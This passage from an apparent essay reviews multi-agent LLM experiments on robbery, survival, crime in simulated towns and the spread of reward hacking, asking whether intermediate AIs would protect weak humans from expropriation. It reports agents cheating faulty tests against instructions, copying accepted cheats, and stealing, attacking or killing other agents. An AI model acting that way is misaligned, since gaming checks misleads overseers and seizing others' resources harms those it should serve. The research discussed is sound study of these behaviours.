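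People rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Random choices would produce a split at least this favourable to Opus about one time in six, so the rankings are weak evidence that anyone noticed a difference.

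Anthropic compared only two models, so the experiment can't show how the loss changes with the size of the gap in ability. The traders were also colleagues, and some had asked their agents to be nice. But the experiment does suggest a use for intermediate agents that doesn't depend on precedent or alliances. The woman could hire the bookkeeping AI to negotiate her rent. She would first have to realise that her own agent was getting her bad deals, and the employees in the experiment mostly didn't realise this about theirs.

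### Robbery and protection

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a society of nine GPT-3.5 agents that could farm, trade, give things away or rob each other. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food. The victim of a robbery could fight or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior and could take its food or land at will, but owed it protection from other robbers.

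In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler. Such rulers protected their subjects from each other. Across 85 runs, robbery attempts fell from 39% of all actions before a single ruler emerged to about 4% afterwards, while farming rose from 48% to 74%.

The ruler didn't protect its subordinates from itself, because the rules forbade them to resist a superior. The remaining robberies made up four per cent of all actions, and the ruler, as one of nine agents, took only about a ninth of the actions. If it committed all of those robberies, it robbed somebody on roughly one day in three.

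The agents in the middle did not protect the weakest. When an agent with subordinates conceded to a stronger one, its subordinates automatically came under the new superior as well. Dai and colleagues wrote this into the rules, so it is weak evidence of what intermediate agents would choose to do. They also kept differences in strength small to stop one agent from dominating early. An agent one standard deviation above the average would beat one equally far below it only about 60% of the time. Changing the spread of strength had little effect on the results.

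A later study, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), tested agents in a setting where no ruler was possible. It placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent died when it ran out of energy, and it could kill the other and take its remaining energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half. GPT-4.1 and both Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

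These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably only six trials for each model. They also depended heavily on the wording. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami link aggression to larger models, but neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4, both large models, attacked. The two agents started out equally strong, and there was no third agent to defend the victim.

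*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town that is the closest thing to a mixed society. Ten agents lived in the town for 15 days and had more than 120 tools, including tools for theft, punching and arson. A constitution banned these crimes. Agents could pass laws and punish each other by vote, and they died if their energy ran out. Four versions of the town each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime counts for the Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns come from Fortune (2026), and those for the Grok and mixed towns come from DigiconAsia.

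| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Crime rates predicted survival poorly. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules but died within a week because they neglected their basic needs. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that the exact numbers varied but the general pattern held.

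According to DigiconAsia, Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but began to steal and intimidate others in the mixed town. This weakens the case that well-behaved agents in the middle will restrain the rest, because the other agents seem to have influenced the Claude agents instead. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but seven of the ten died, which also left fewer thieves and victims.

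Law-abiding agents could have tried to punish the thieves by vote, but a proposal needed 70% support, so with all ten agents present, four could block it. Grace's account of law requires only a majority of the power, so protection was harder to organise in this town than in her model. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with only Grok agents and added punishments. The punishments didn't change the main offender's behaviour, and the agents took no action against an organisation that cheated while running the platform.

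The models in the mixed town differed in temperament and skill, but they all had the same tools and starting resources, so none was weak in the way that the woman with the field is.

### Does one violation invite others?

Assadi's argument relies on the precedent effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a similar effect, with cheating instead of theft, in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task properly.

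When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Punishing the first cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Grace expects punishment to stop would-be thieves from joining in. Most of these agents copied the offence even after reading about a punishment, although nothing shows that they expected to suffer the same penalty or cared about it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

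Vaid offers two explanations. Other agents may see an accepted cheat as permission, and it also shows them a method that works. A successful seizure of human property could have both effects, especially if a court or legislature approved it.

To see how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents behaved differently even though they were all copies of one model with identical weights. Anyone relying on copies to behave the same way would have to control what each of them sees.

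The effect didn't always last. When the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. In a different experiment, agents worked on one problem right after another in a single conversation. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

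Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, a message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 64% to 21%. In another, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record already listed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. These results support the idea that a bookkeeping AI too weak to fight could still protect the woman by raising the alarm, but only if it did so before the first seizure was officially approved.

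Models also differed in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

These results suggest that violations can spread, but that is only half of Assadi's argument. The other half is that strong agents hold back because they foresee this spread and fear becoming victims. Vaid's agents lost nothing when others cheated, whereas the bystanders in Gavrilets's model defend a victim because the bully's gain hurts them. Cheating on a test also takes nothing from a weaker agent. If AIs copied seizures as readily as these agents copied cheating, but didn't fear being next, the precedent effect would only make expropriation spread faster.

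### Agents with little to lose

None of these experiments gave agents property that they clearly cared about. The money in Project Deal belonged to employees. Dai and colleagues wrote self-interest into their agents' prompts. The GPT-5-mini agents in Emergence World didn't maintain the energy that kept them alive, and an agent that neglects its own survival probably won't care much about whether taking others' property sets a precedent.

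The agents also had little time to become obsolete. Emergence World ran for 15 days and Project Deal for a week, whereas Assadi's AIs expect to live on their savings after better models replace them. Good behaviour in such short tests may come from training in politeness and rule-following. That training could protect the woman too, but only if developers kept training AIs that way, and the protection might disappear if less scrupulous AIs earned more and made more copies of themselves.

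No published experiment appears to keep the strongest and weakest agents fixed while varying the number of levels between them. The six Qwen models that Zhu and colleagues used would be a reasonable start, but they only bargained in pairs. A better test would let agents of several sizes keep property for a long time, form alliances and rob each other, and then measure what the weakest still owned. It would also have to keep the total number of agents the same, so that adding levels didn't add potential thieves or defenders.

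Such an experiment might need quite a few levels. Suppose each level has one agent, the weakest has 1 unit of power and the strongest has 16, and power increases by the same ratio at each step. With five levels, that ratio is 2, and the strongest agent outweighs the other four combined. With six levels, the ratio falls to about 1.74, and the other five have about 20 units combined against the strongest agent's 16. An experiment with only three intermediate agents could therefore find no protection even if a fourth would have made it possible.
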